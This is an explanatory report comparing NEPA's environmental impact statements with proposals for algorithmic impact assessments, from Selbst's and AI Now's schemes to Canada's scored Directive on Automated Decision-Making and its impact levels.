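# Algorithmic impact assessments modelled on NEPA's environmental impact statements

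## How NEPA's environmental impact statements work and what they have achieved

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a study of how an automated decision system is likely to affect people, which an organisation carries out before using the system. An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people or helps officials make them, for instance by scoring benefit claims or suggesting where police should patrol. In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, proposed requiring public agencies to write such assessments, and Canada's federal government adopted its own version the following year. Much of the idea came from an American law, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which since 1970 has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their plans before acting on them.

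### Why Congress passed NEPA

In the 1960s, federal agencies built dams, funded highways and licensed nuclear plants under statutes that directed them to do so. *Environmental Decisionmaking by Federal Agencies*, an article in the *Environmental Law Reporter*, notes that environmental protection counted for very little in their decisions. People who lived near a project had few chances to object beforehand and little recourse afterwards, according to *The National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), a review of the law's first 25 years by the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ). CEQ, a White House body created by NEPA, oversees how agencies carry out the law.

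NEPA works mainly by requiring the responsible federal agency to write a "detailed statement" of the consequences and alternatives before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. This became the environmental impact statement (EIS). The act is barely three pages long and, unlike the Clean Air Act of 1970, which set limits on air pollution, it sets no standard that a dam or a road has to meet. The hope was that an agency that had to examine the harm in advance and show others its findings would often choose to do less harm.

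The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) set out the procedure in binding rules in 1978. Those rules still applied, with few changes, in 2017, when legal scholars were starting to adapt them to algorithms. Since 2023, Congress, the courts and the White House have changed the system considerably.

### From proposal to decision

Suppose it is 2017 and a state wants federal money for a highway bypass that would cross a wetland. The money makes the road a federal action, so the Federal Highway Administration has to decide how closely to study it. *Toward NEPA performance* (Emerson, Baldwin and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps. Each agency keeps a list of routine actions, such as resurfacing a road, that normally do no significant harm. An action on the list gets a "categorical exclusion" and goes ahead without detailed review, unless something unusual suggests it could do damage. A new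 road through a wetland would not qualify.

If an agency is unsure whether a project's environmental harm would be significant, it writes an environmental assessment, a short public document meant to settle the question. If the agency concludes that the harm would not be significant, it issues a finding of no significant impact (FONSI), and the project can go ahead. Agencies largely set their own procedures for these assessments, and many do not invite public comment on them.

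An agency must prepare a full EIS if its initial assessment finds that a project is likely to cause significant environmental harm, or if it expected such harm from the start. It first publishes a notice of intent in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette. It then begins "scoping", in which residents, tribes, local governments and other federal agencies suggest which effects and alternatives to study. Staff or consultants write a draft, and the public gets at least 45 days to comment on it. The agency must respond in the final statement by correcting the analysis, adding an alternative or explaining why it did neither. Administrative lawyers call this exchange "notice and comment".

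After the final EIS, the agency normally waits at least 30 days and then signs a record of decision. This document states what the agency decided, which alternatives it considered and what mitigation (measures to reduce the harm) it will carry out. It must also name the alternative that would have been best for the environment, even if the agency chose a different one.

The public's role in this process comes mostly from CEQ's rules. The original statute required agencies to consult other agencies and to make the statement public, but it did not provide for scoping or a comment period on a draft.

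### What a statement contains

The 1970 statute listed five topics: the environmental impact of the action, the harm that the agency could not avoid, the alternatives, the trade-off between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any resources that the project would use up for good. CEQ's rules arranged this material into a standard document. Besides a summary, a list of the people who prepared the statement, an index and appendices, the document had four main sections, and for the bypass they would look something like this:

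- Purpose and need: the problem the agency wants to solve, such as congestion in the town centre.
- Alternatives, including the proposed action: the bypass, set beside other ways of dealing with the congestion.
- Affected environment: the present state of the wetland, the river and the neighbourhoods near the route.
- Environmental consequences: what each alternative would do to them, including its effect in combination with other projects in the area.

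The CEQ rules in force in 2017 called the alternatives section "the heart" of the statement (Feldman and Nichols, 2017, *NEPA's Scientific and Information Standards*). Courts have called it the "linchpin", as Kanatas and Smith note in a law review article on mitigation. The agency had to evaluate every reasonable alternative, explain why it dropped the others, and always include the option of taking no action. For the bypass, the alternatives might include a different route, a wider version of the existing road, better buses, and no new road.

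The no-action option matters because it supplies the baseline. A study of a proposed bypass alone would show how many acres of wetland the road would fill. Including the no-action option also shows how bad traffic would get if nothing were built, so readers can judge whether the bypass is worth the lost wetland.

An agency can narrow this comparison before it starts. If it defines the purpose as "a four-lane road east of the town", it can exclude buses and a wider main street without analysing them. Courts have given agencies considerable discretion over which alternatives to study. Nicholson (2025) reports in the *2024 Annual NEPA Report*, the yearly review of the field's professional association, that federal appeals courts ruled on the choice of alternatives in nine cases in 2024 and sided with the agency in seven. In one of the seven, the court held that federal agencies did not have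 to study other sites for the Obama Presidential Center in Chicago because they had no say over its location. The Forest Service lost one of the other two because it had considered only plans to expand the killing of prairie dogs, although its own record contained workable alternatives.

### Why courts check the procedure and not the decision

The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) cannot stop a project, and NEPA sets up no inspectorate. Outsiders (environmental groups, neighbours, towns, sometimes rival companies) enforce the law by suing the agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal decisions. If they win, the court usually tells the agency to redo the study, and the project may have to wait until that is done.

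Judges at first seemed as if they might make NEPA very strong. In 1971, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the Atomic Energy Commission in a case about the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant in Maryland. The commission's licensing boards could ignore environmental questions that no outside party had raised. The court wrote that Congress had not meant NEPA to be "a paper tiger".

The Supreme Court later limited how far judges can go in reviewing an agency's decision. *Strycker's Bay Neighborhood Council v. Karlen* (1980) concerned low-income housing in Manhattan. The federal housing department had considered other sites and rejected them because moving would have delayed the project by two years or more. An appeals court thought the department should have given environmental concerns decisive weight. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that once an agency has considered the environmental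 consequences, judges may not replace its choice with their own.

In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Forest Service had approved a permit for a ski resort in Washington State, and a lower court had required a complete plan to offset the harm to a herd of mule deer. The Supreme Court held that the impact statement had to discuss mitigation in reasonable detail, but that NEPA did not require the agency to adopt a plan or even finish one. The Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected to lose every deer in the herd, the Court said, provided that it had studied the harm first.

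This is what lawyers mean when they say NEPA imposes a procedural duty. The act's text supports this reading, because its goals, such as "productive harmony" between people and nature, are too broad for a judge to use in deciding whether a particular road should go ahead, while the requirement to prepare a statement is specific enough to enforce. In *Robertson* the justices also assumed that the procedure would almost always influence the decision, and much of the argument over NEPA is about whether it does.

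When a project is blocked outright, it tends to be under a law other than NEPA. The Council on Environmental Quality describes a 12-mile expressway in Connecticut whose environmental review began in 1973 and took 12 years. The state still preferred the expressway after the review, and NEPA alone would have let it go ahead. But in 1989 the Army Corps of Engineers refused a wetlands permit required under a separate law, partly because the state could widen the existing highway instead.

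### How many statements, how long and how slow

About 99% of reviews end with a categorical exclusion or an environmental assessment rather than a full EIS, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). The figure is approximate because nobody keeps a government-wide count. It is based on records of stimulus projects from around 2010 and on transport department data. Full statements have become rarer. Agencies filed about 2,000 in 1973, counting drafts and revisions, and 608 in 1995; Nicholson counts 221 for 2024. By 1993 agencies were writing an estimated 50,000 environmental assessments a year.

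The statements that do appear are slow. *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2017)* (2018), by the Council on Environmental Quality, measured the time from the notice of intent to the record of decision for 1,161 statements. The median was 3.6 years. The mean was 4.5 years, because some reviews took far longer, two of them more than 20 years. Producing the draft took 58% of the time on average. The bypass would probably have been among the slower cases, since the median for the Federal Highway Administration's 114 statements was nearly seven years.

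The median time to complete a review, measured to the record of decision, fell from 3.5 years in 2010–2018 to 2.5 years in 2021–2024. CEQ's headline figure for 2024 is 2.2 years, but it counts time only to the final EIS, so it cannot be compared with the earlier figures.

Neither timing report tried to separate the causes of this delay, so it is hard to say how much of it is due to NEPA itself. CEQ counted periods when a project stalled because money ran out or priorities changed, which makes the process look slower than it is. But it also left out work done before the notice of intent, which is considerable at some agencies.

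The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) counted the pages of 568 final statements for *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2017)* (2019) and found a median of 445, excluding appendices. The median appendix was another 432 pages. CEQ's rules said that the main text should normally be under 150 pages, or under 300 for an unusually complex proposal, but only about 7% of the statements were 150 pages or shorter. The comparison is slightly unfair because the count included summaries, lists and often public comments, which the limits didn't cover. Even so, the statements were long for residents who had 45 days to comment.

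### The evidence on results

In the 1980s, Paul Culhane and colleagues compared 239 forecasts from a cross-section of 29 impact statements with what had actually happened. They found few plainly wrong forecasts and few unforeseen effects. But only 30% of the impacts were clearly close to the forecast, and almost as many counted as accurate mainly because the forecast was vague. For example, a forecast of "some reduction" in fish numbers is unlikely to be wrong, but it is not much help to anyone choosing between two dams. The percentages are rough because the audit relied on whatever data had survived.

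There is surprisingly little research on whether NEPA changes decisions, which accurate forecasts alone would not show. Emerson and colleagues describe two studies with opposite results. Ginger and Mohai (1993) analysed several hundred statements on proposed wilderness areas and found that the process had little effect on agencies' decisions. Ruple and Capone (2016) looked at 16 statements on oil and gas projects and found that the expected damage fell substantially between the draft and the final version.

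The two studies may not conflict, because Congress makes the final decision on wilderness areas, whereas the agencies that wrote the oil and gas statements also decided on the projects. The second study is encouraging about the comment stage in particular, since that stage comes between the draft and final statements. But the study is small, and it measured predicted damage, which may differ from the damage the wells later caused. Emerson and colleagues note that most research in the field either surveys practitioners or examines only a dozen or two of the thousands of statements agencies have written.

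CEQ's 1997 review, like the surveys, records opinions. CEQ gathered the views of 11 groups, among them federal agencies, states, businesses, academics and campaigners. It deliberately included critics and put more effort into finding weaknesses than strengths. Participants credited NEPA above all with opening federal decisions to the people who would live with the results, and many believed that this had improved projects. They also said that agencies often began environmental reviews after they had, in effect, made up their minds, and CEQ concluded that agencies had spent millions of dollars on documents that had little influence. The participants knew the process well, but many had a stake in it. CEQ is also in charge of NEPA, so the review's criticisms are more persuasive than its praise.

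Appeals courts issued 26 substantive NEPA rulings in 2024, and agencies lost six of them in whole or in part, according to Nicholson's list. Two of the six losses involved categorical exclusions and four involved full impact statements; none involved an environmental assessment. Between 2006 and 2024 the appeals courts issued 439 such rulings, about 23 a year, half of them from the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. That is very few compared with tens of thousands of reviews, but the count excludes trial courts and settlements, and it can't measure how the threat of a lawsuit affects an agency that wants to avoid one. A high success rate is also ambiguous, because agencies might win on the strength of their studies, because judges defer to them, or because they pad the record so that no judge could find it inadequate.

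### The critics, and Karkkainen's case for monitoring

Some people criticize NEPA as slow and expensive, and others as too weak. The legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen argued in *Toward a smarter NEPA* (2002) that both complaints have the same cause. An EIS is a prediction, and a prediction about a complicated landscape is always open to dispute, so an agency that fears a lawsuit over what it left out will include everything. The result, in his view, is a large, costly and uninformative document. CEQ has also listed possible legal challenges among the factors that may make statements longer.

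Agencies can also avoid the full statement. Say the environmental assessment for the bypass shows that the road would significantly damage the wetland. The highway agency can promise to build a replacement wetland nearby, conclude that the remaining damage is no longer significant, and issue what practitioners call a "mitigated finding of no significant impact". CEQ's 1997 review found that these were becoming more common. Some of its participants suspected agencies of using them to avoid the deeper analysis, wider set of alternatives and public comment that come with an EIS.

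Karkkainen saw agencies' efforts to avoid writing an EIS as beneficial as well as evasive. In his account, the EIS works as a "penalty default", a term from contract law for a rule so unattractive that people will go to some trouble to avoid it. Agencies design less harmful projects so that they don't have to write an EIS. If he is right, a count of finished statements will miss some of NEPA's best results.

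NEPA does not require an agency to go back and check whether the replacement wetland grew, or whether the damage stayed below the level that would have triggered a full environmental impact statement. The study is not updated after approval, and the agency learns nothing from its mistakes. Karkkainen therefore proposed that agencies put less effort into prediction and more into monitoring a project's actual effects, adjusting the mitigation when it fell short, and managing environmental performance over the project's whole life.

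Participants in CEQ's review had come to a similar view five years earlier, and most wanted agencies to monitor projects once they were under way. They were more cautious about where adjusting a project in response would work, and most favoured it where lasting damage was unlikely. An agency can change grazing rules after a bad year, but it can't easily remove a road. For decisions that are hard to reverse, agencies still have to rely mainly on the study done beforehand, however imperfect its forecasts.

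NEPA's defenders reply that the law changed how agencies plan, and that its critics overlook this. Admiral James Watkins, the energy secretary under the first President Bush, told a congressional committee in 1992 that the NEPA process had kept his department from being pushed into the wrong technology for making tritium, a material for nuclear weapons. The department later used a NEPA review to rework a plan for its radioactive waste tanks, saving about $435 million. CEQ picked these as showcase examples, but they do at least show that a review can matter when the person in charge wants to use it.

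Serge Taylor gave the most developed explanation of how impact statements change agencies' decisions in *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service. Both agencies had to hire biologists and other environmental specialists to write the statements. These specialists also sat in on planning and could object to a bad project long before the public saw a draft. They had little power over the agencies' engineers on their own, but their warnings mattered because environmental groups could read the statement, spot what was missing and sue. The groups, in turn, depended on the specialists to get the facts into the document. If Taylor was right, requiring impact statements would do much less in an agency that had no such specialists, or whose statements no one outside could challenge.

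## From environmental statements to algorithms: the proposals of 2015 to 2018

The US government required impact assessments for computer systems well before anyone proposed them for algorithms. Under the E-Government Act of 2002, a federal agency that builds or buys a system holding personal information must write a privacy impact assessment, which identifies privacy risks and considers alternatives and ways to reduce the harm. The assessment resembles a small EIS, but nobody can sue over an inadequate one. Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008) found that quality varied with the staff who wrote the assessments and how much agency leaders cared about privacy. Taylor's account of NEPA would predict this variation, because the specialists could not use the threat of a lawsuit to support their work.

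### Surveillance as pollution

The law professor Michael Froomkin (2015) proposed a stronger requirement in *Regulating Mass Surveillance as Privacy Pollution*. He compared mass surveillance to pollution because a shop that tracks its customers' phones, like a factory that pollutes the air, benefits while other people bear the harm, often without knowing. Under his proposal, public bodies and private companies would have to publish "privacy impact notices" before they began collecting personal data on a large scale. He kept most of NEPA's features, including categorical exclusions, findings of no significant impact and lawsuits over incomplete statements. He added follow-up reports on whether mitigation had worked, and he wanted each notice to expire after perhaps five years, because better face recognition can make an old camera much more intrusive.

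Froomkin cited a few cases as evidence that disclosure restrains surveillance. The department store chain Nordstrom stopped tracking customers' phones days after the practice became public. Seattle's police switched off a network of 160 wireless access points, which could track phones around the city centre, soon after a local newspaper revealed it. Publicity seems to have mattered in both cases, but it came from the press, and a long official notice might not have attracted as much attention.

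### Selbst's algorithmic impact statement

Predictive policing software uses past data to forecast where crimes will happen or who is likely to be involved in them. If the data come from heavily patrolled neighbourhoods, the software can send officers back there to make more arrests for minor offences. In *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (2018, presented in draft in 2017), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst argued that police departments were buying such tools without knowing whether they worked or whom they harmed. Two rigorous evaluations, in Chicago and in Shreveport, Louisiana, had found no benefit over ordinary policing.

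He proposed that a department should have to publish an "algorithmic impact statement" before adopting the software. CEQ's rule on the alternatives section of an EIS had six requirements, and Selbst thought that five of them carried over directly:

- Reasonable alternatives: the department explains its design choices, then measures how well each candidate system works and how unequally it affects different racial groups. It doesn't have to explain why the results differ.
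- Enough detail on each alternative for outsiders to compare them.
- No action: the department considers doing without the software, which forces it to ask whether the software would be better or worse than its present, already unequal, policing.
- A preferred option, named in the draft so that commenters know what the department is likely to do.
- Mitigation: Chicago, for example, originally planned to offer social services to people on its list of those most likely to be involved in a shooting. It used the list for surveillance instead.

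He left out the requirement to study alternatives outside the agency's jurisdiction, since only police departments decide whether to use policing software. He would restore it if the law covered other agencies, because one agency might hold data that could make another's system fairer.

Reasonable alternatives are harder to identify for software than for roads. A highway has a few plausible routes, but a designer can produce a practically unlimited number of algorithms by changing the data or the outcome to predict. Selbst left the choice of alternatives mostly to professional judgement. He expected lawsuits over that choice and thought the threat of them was necessary, because some departments would otherwise write as little as possible.

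As under NEPA, the public would comment twice, first when the department was deciding what to study and again on the draft. Selbst thought the early round would help expose disagreements about fairness. A risk score can be equally reliable for Black and white defendants and still wrongly label more Black defendants as dangerous, and engineers who choose between these standards may not realise they are making a moral choice. Once a commenter raised the issue, the department would have to explain which standard it had chosen and why.

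Selbst departed furthest from NEPA on the role of the courts. He wanted judges to review the substance of a police department's choice as well as its procedure, under a statute that made preventing discrimination its explicit purpose and gave that purpose extra weight. Judges still could not simply substitute their own choice, partly because the police know more about local crime and partly because people disagree about what counts as discrimination. That disagreement is a problem for his proposal, because NEPA's goals proved too vague for judges to enforce, and "prevent discrimination" may not help them much more when the parties dispute what discrimination means. Selbst recognised this, and doubted that judges, who usually defer to the police, would be eager to intervene. He still concluded that substantive review would do more good than harm.

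Many American police departments have ten or fewer officers and could hardly afford an EIS. Selbst replied that small towns rarely need predictive software, that states could share the cost, and that some expense would be useful if it made departments think before accepting a cheap tool. He also suggested an exemption modelled on NEPA's finding of no significant impact. A department could skip the full statement if its software passed a standard test for unequal effects, which would reward it for choosing a fairer system at the start, but the test did not yet exist. Selbst left open how often a department should redo its statement, although police are likely to update software much more often than a highway agency rebuilds a road.

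### AI Now's proposal, step by step

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea to public agencies of every kind. The report, which the AI Now Institute published in April 2018, used a recent scandal in New Orleans as an example. The data-analysis company Palantir had given the city's police its platform for free under an agreement dated February 2012, and the city council was less likely to notice a gift than a purchase. In February 2018 a journalist revealed that the police had been using the platform for predictive policing, and the mayor's office let the contract expire.

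Under AI Now's scheme, the New Orleans police would have started by publishing their definition of an "automated decision system". Reisman and colleagues let each agency write its own, since a definition could be so broad that it covered a spell-checker or so narrow that it missed software that assigns children to schools. An agency would have to publish a definition even if it believed it had no such systems, so the public could judge whether the definition was reasonable. In New Orleans, a definition limited to software that makes decisions by itself might have left out a platform that only supplies officers with analysis.

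The police would then have had to disclose the system's existence, purpose, reach and timetable, and the rules for its use. The duty applied to systems already in use as well as planned ones, whether bought, donated or funded by a grant.

The police would next have carried out a self-assessment, examining the platform for inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities, and saying how they would deal with any problems. They would have had to talk to affected residents before the formal comment period and explain why the platform would do those residents more good than harm. The document would have needed enough technical detail for experts to check it, and a plain summary for everyone else.

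The agency's last task before adopting a system was to plan for outside researchers to examine it once it was running, for example within about six months. Researchers would often need only the inputs, the outputs and basic information about the algorithm, but for many systems the agency would also have to supply training data or records of past decisions. Residents could suggest researchers they trusted and help frame the questions. The agency would keep a public log of who had access, and the researchers would publish their findings.

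The public would comment on these documents, together or one at a time as the agency preferred. If the agency then refused to fix a problem, people could challenge it before an oversight body or in court for hiding a system, accepting a vendor's excessive secrecy claims or failing to address a serious harm. The agency would also renew the assessment regularly. Reisman and colleagues gave every two years as an example, with a lighter update if little had changed. On that schedule, the New Orleans platform would have come up for renewal at least twice before the press found it.

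Reisman and colleagues wrote that an assessment would have exposed the system to more rigorous review and that the city might have rejected it outright. More review would have followed if the police had complied, but rejection is conjecture. The council might have approved the platform, perhaps with conditions, and Reisman and colleagues described its racial bias only as a possibility. Compliance is also uncertain, partly because outsiders can't easily challenge a system they have never heard of. When Seattle's police installed their wireless network, an ordinance already required departments to submit protocols for surveillance equipment to the city council, and Froomkin notes that the police may have broken it.

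Vendors often claim that their software is a trade secret. Reisman and colleagues replied that a system's existence, its purpose and the results of the agency's own assessment are unlikely to be commercial secrets. They told agencies to settle any other secrecy claims before signing a contract and, at a minimum, to have the vendor waive secrecy over testing, validation and unequal effects on different groups. An agency that is paying for software can insist on this more easily than one that is accepting it as a gift, as the New Orleans police did. Selbst was less worried about secrecy because an auditor can test a system for unequal effects without seeing its code. He also thought that a legislature could override trade secret protection by statute.

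Reisman and colleagues also worried that outside audits would become an "unfunded tax" on researchers and communities, and that in-house auditors might become too close to the people they were checking. They suggested paying outside auditors from a dedicated fund, supporting community boards that would review research proposals, or creating an independent oversight office like an inspector general's. They did not choose among these options or estimate their costs.

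### What changed from NEPA

| | EIS under NEPA (2017 rules) | Algorithmic impact statement | AI Now's AIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Federal actions with significant environmental effects | Predictive policing software | Systems that fit the agency's published definition |
| Ways to avoid a full study | Categorical exclusions and short assessments | Similar, such as passing a standard test | None beyond the definition |
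| Alternatives | All reasonable ones, and no action | The same | No duty to compare |
| Public comment | On the scope and on the draft | The same | On the agency's disclosures, in a format it chooses |
| After adoption | No general duty to monitor | Left open | Researcher access and regular renewal |
| Court review | Procedure | Procedure and substance | Procedure and substance, with an oversight body as another route |

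AI Now's biggest omission is the comparison of alternatives, which CEQ had called the heart of an EIS. An agency had to show that its chosen system would do more good than harm, but it didn't have to ask whether a simpler tool, or none, would do better. The New Orleans police could have met that test without considering any other way to reduce violence. Selbst had warned about this weakness in other kinds of impact statement, arguing that a statement is less likely to lead to a better plan when the only question is whether to approve one that already has momentum. AI Now's assessment would at least have come before the agency signed a contract, when rejecting the system was still cheap.

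The continuing access and the renewals improve on NEPA and partly answer Karkkainen's complaint that agencies never check their predictions. They also suit software better than roads, since an agency can alter or switch off a program after a bad audit. Froomkin had pointed out that monitoring should also be cheaper, because a data system already records much of what a reviewer needs.

AI Now's challenge period went much further than NEPA. A court that finds an EIS inadequate normally orders the agency to redo it, whereas Reisman and colleagues wanted the public to be able to stop a system that failed to benefit the communities it affected. They did not say who would judge the benefit or by what standard, and members of a community can disagree about it. Selbst noted, for example, that some residents of a high-crime neighbourhood may want more police there. The precedent Reisman and colleagues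 cited, a law in Santa Clara County, California, lets elected supervisors decide on new surveillance technology, so a judge does not have to settle such disagreements.

Whether NEPA was worth copying received little attention. Reisman and colleagues acknowledged that impact statements had "by no means solved" environmental problems, but credited them with making agencies more sensitive to the environment and informing the public. They supported this with a footnote quoting one sentence by Bamberger and Mulligan, who wrote that many people in and around government considered NEPA a success in this respect. That is second-hand evidence of opinion, and it doesn't identify which part of NEPA deserved the credit. Selbst engaged more with the critics and with Taylor's work, but he too had no direct evidence that the model would work in a police department.

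### Who decides what counts as an impact

All three proposals assume that an agency can list a system's impacts much as it might count the acres of wetland under a road. *Assembling Accountability* (2021), by Emanuel Moss, Elizabeth Anne Watkins and colleagues at Data & Society, another research institute in New York, argued that this is a mistake, because an "impact" is a measure that assessors construct to represent harm to people, and it can miss part of that harm. For example, a welfare office might judge its software by the percentage of claims it decides wrongly. That figure would not show that one family went without food money for two months while it appealed. Whoever picks the measures therefore strongly influences which harms the agency must answer for.

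Froomkin and Selbst had each conceded part of this point. Froomkin wrote that privacy has no standard unit, whereas an inspector can measure pollution in a sample of air or water. Selbst wrote that there is no agreed standard of fairness. Environmental assessors also choose what to measure, but they have had decades to debate those choices and settle on conventions.

Reisman and colleagues also saw some of this danger, warning that assessors often describe the effects on the dominant culture and overlook everyone else. They asked agencies to consider harms of representation, such as Google's photo software labelling pictures of Black people as gorillas, as well as the denial of loans or services. Under their proposal, early consultation and researchers chosen with residents' help would let more people identify harms. But the agency would still write the assessment, so residents whose concerns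 it left out would have to challenge it formally.

Their example of what can go wrong was a highway in Corpus Christi, Texas. In their account, residents of a historically Black neighbourhood won a multi-million-dollar settlement against the Federal Highway Administration because the environmental assessment had failed to predict that the road would segregate them further. The agency's *Letter of Finding* (2017) describes the case differently. Two Black residents of the Hillcrest neighbourhood had complained about the Texas Department of Transportation under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The federal agency investigated the complaint and reached an agreement with the state.

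The state's EIS had compared several routes for a new harbour bridge. Texas chose one between Hillcrest and neighbouring Washington-Coles, although a route largely along the existing highway would have cost less to build. About 36% of the two neighbourhoods' residents were Black, compared with 4.3% in the city as a whole. The civil-rights investigators accepted the EIS's measurements as valid and relied mainly on them, but they asked different questions: whether Black residents would bear a disproportionate share of the harm, and whether the state could justify it.

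The Corpus Christi case supports the Data & Society argument, since the same measurements led to a different conclusion when someone else assessed them under a different law. But it counts against notice and comment, which Reisman and colleagues hoped would prevent such harms, because NEPA already required a comment process there and the residents' complaint was partly about how Texas had run it.

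In the Federal Highway Administration's *Voluntary Resolution Agreement* of December 2015, Texas kept its route and denied breaking the law. It promised to buy the homes of owners who wanted to leave, help them and their tenants relocate, and consult a board of residents at least every quarter. The Texas Tribune (2017) reported that, more than a year later, residents were still waiting for the relocation money while officials argued over whether absentee landlords and undocumented immigrants qualified. But the agreement required the state to send the federal agency a progress report every quarter and allowed for sanctions if it failed to comply. TxDOT's *Harbor Bridge VRA Quarterly Report* (2026) shows that the state was still sending those reports in February 2026, a decade after the federal government approved the bridge.

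## Canada's scored questionnaire, 2019 to 2026

Canadian officials began work on a rule for their own government before AI Now published its proposal. In the summer of 2017, Michael Karlin wrote a white paper on AI in government. He worked for the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which serves the committee of cabinet ministers that approves departments' funding. That October he was assigned to draft a directive. *Directive* (Mabkhout, 2026), an entry in a Canadian legal dictionary, describes an open process with experts from several countries and disciplines. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect on 1 April 2019, and departments had a year to comply.

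The drafters replaced the long written report with an online questionnaire, also called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. A department's answers earn points, which determine the system's impact level, from I to IV. The level determines which safeguards the department must adopt. NEPA imposes only a procedural duty, so it doesn't require an agency to adopt safeguards based on its assessment.

### Which systems the directive covers

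The directive binds about 97 federal departments, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It applies when software makes or supports an "administrative decision", meaning one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.

The directive would cover, for example, software that decided applications for a disability benefit, whether it used machine learning or simple rules devised by officials. It would also cover software that only scored or summarised applications for an officer who made the final decision. It would not cover a program that only rejected applicants below an age fixed by law, because applying a clear legal rule takes no judgement. Departments share one definition, so they have less room for evasion than under AI Now's scheme, in which each agency would have written its own.

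The directive has large gaps, however. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt because of the statute that created it. The Canadian Armed Forces are also exempt, although the Department of National Defence is not. The directive does not cover national security systems, but the Secretariat encourages departments to follow as much of it as they safely can. It also exempts laboratory experiments, but not pilots that affect real applicants.

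The directive doesn't apply to systems that departments developed or bought before April 2020 until someone changes them significantly. Retraining a model usually doesn't count as a significant change, but using it on a new group of people does. AI Now had wanted agencies to disclose and assess their existing systems too.

### Assessment at design and again before launch

The department should complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when the result shows which safeguards it will have to build in, and again shortly before launch, to check that the answers still describe the system. It then publishes the second version on the Open Government Portal, a federal website for public documents.

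This timing helps the designers more than the public, who may first see the assessment when the software is finished. NEPA's rules, by contrast, required agencies to publish a draft before they formally decided.

After launch, the department must update the assessment on a schedule it chooses and whenever the system's function or scope changes. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for high-impact systems and those that affect many people. The department must also keep checking the system's results for unfair or unexpected outcomes. As written, these rules partly provide the monitoring that Karkkainen found missing from NEPA.

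### The amendments of 2023 and 2025

The Treasury Board originally planned to review the directive every six months, which left the responsible team revising it almost continuously. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) lengthened the interval to two years. The amendments also extended the directive to decisions about federal employees, such as hiring and security screening. They required departments to publish assessments and peer reviews before launch and added questions about the reasons for automation and its effects on people with disabilities.

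The text now in force dates from 2025. Mabkhout reports that it requires departments to approve an assessment before publishing it and to test their systems for threats to human rights as well as bias. The text also exempts systems used only for research.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) also proposed a list of unacceptable uses of AI, such as police action against someone based only on a predicted crime score. The list would have gone into a separate rule, the Directive on Service and Digital. Such a ban limits the decision itself, which NEPA never does. The review proposed dropping the Directive on Automated Decision-Making's requirement to release government-owned source code, on the grounds that departments did not have to release any other code. Dropping the requirement would make independent testing harder.

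### How the scoring works

The version of May 2026 has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* allots the points like this:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Risk: project | 10 | 22 |
| Risk: system | 9 | 17 |
| Risk: algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Risk: decision | 1 | 8 |
| Risk: impact | 20 | 52 |
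| Risk: data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Mitigation: consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Mitigation: other measures | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The impact questions cover matters such as rights, health, income and how easily the department could reverse a decision. They are worth slightly fewer points than the questions about data, so a system can score more for the information it uses than for its effects on people.

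A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points first takes 15% off its risk score. The risk score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level: up to 25% is Level I, 26–50% is Level II, 51–75% is Level III and anything higher is Level IV.

If the benefit software scores 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, it is at Level III. The department needs at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points to meet the 80% threshold for a 15% reduction in its risk score. That reduction would lower the score to 76.5, or 45%, and move the software to Level II. With 61 mitigation points, the software would stay at Level III.

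The discount resembles NEPA's mitigated finding of no significant impact, in which an agency avoids the full study by promising to reduce the harm. A department could qualify for the discount without consulting anyone, because consultations are worth only 10 of the 77 points and it could still earn the other 67.

Under an odder rule from the Secretariat, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question has to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions an unknown answer makes the system look safer. The second assessment should catch some of these answers, and so should the peer reviewers, whose first task is to check the assessment and the impact level. But Level I systems don't need peer review, so a department whose unknown answers kept its system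 at Level I would avoid that check.

### What changes between the levels

The safeguards in this table come from *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the draft that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat put out for consultation before the 2025 revision. An assistant deputy minister is a senior official, and a deputy head is the top civil servant in a department.

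| Safeguard | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice that software is involved | Yes | Yes | Yes, pointing to a published explanation | As Level III |
| Explanation | General account of the system | Also individual reasons for a refusal | As Level II | As Level II |
| Final decision | Software may make it | Software may make it | A person must make it | A person must make it |
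| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The row on explanations is the least certain, because slides from the same review listed individual reasons only for Levels III and IV. Mabkhout confirms that the 2025 text requires a human to make the final decision only at the top two levels.

The 62nd mitigation point therefore makes a large difference for the benefit software. At Level II, the software could refuse a disability claim before an official had looked at it. Staff would monitor quality and could overturn its decisions. At Level III, an official would have to make the final decision, the deputy head would have to approve the system, and staff would also need recurring technical training. The number of peer reviewers would stay the same.

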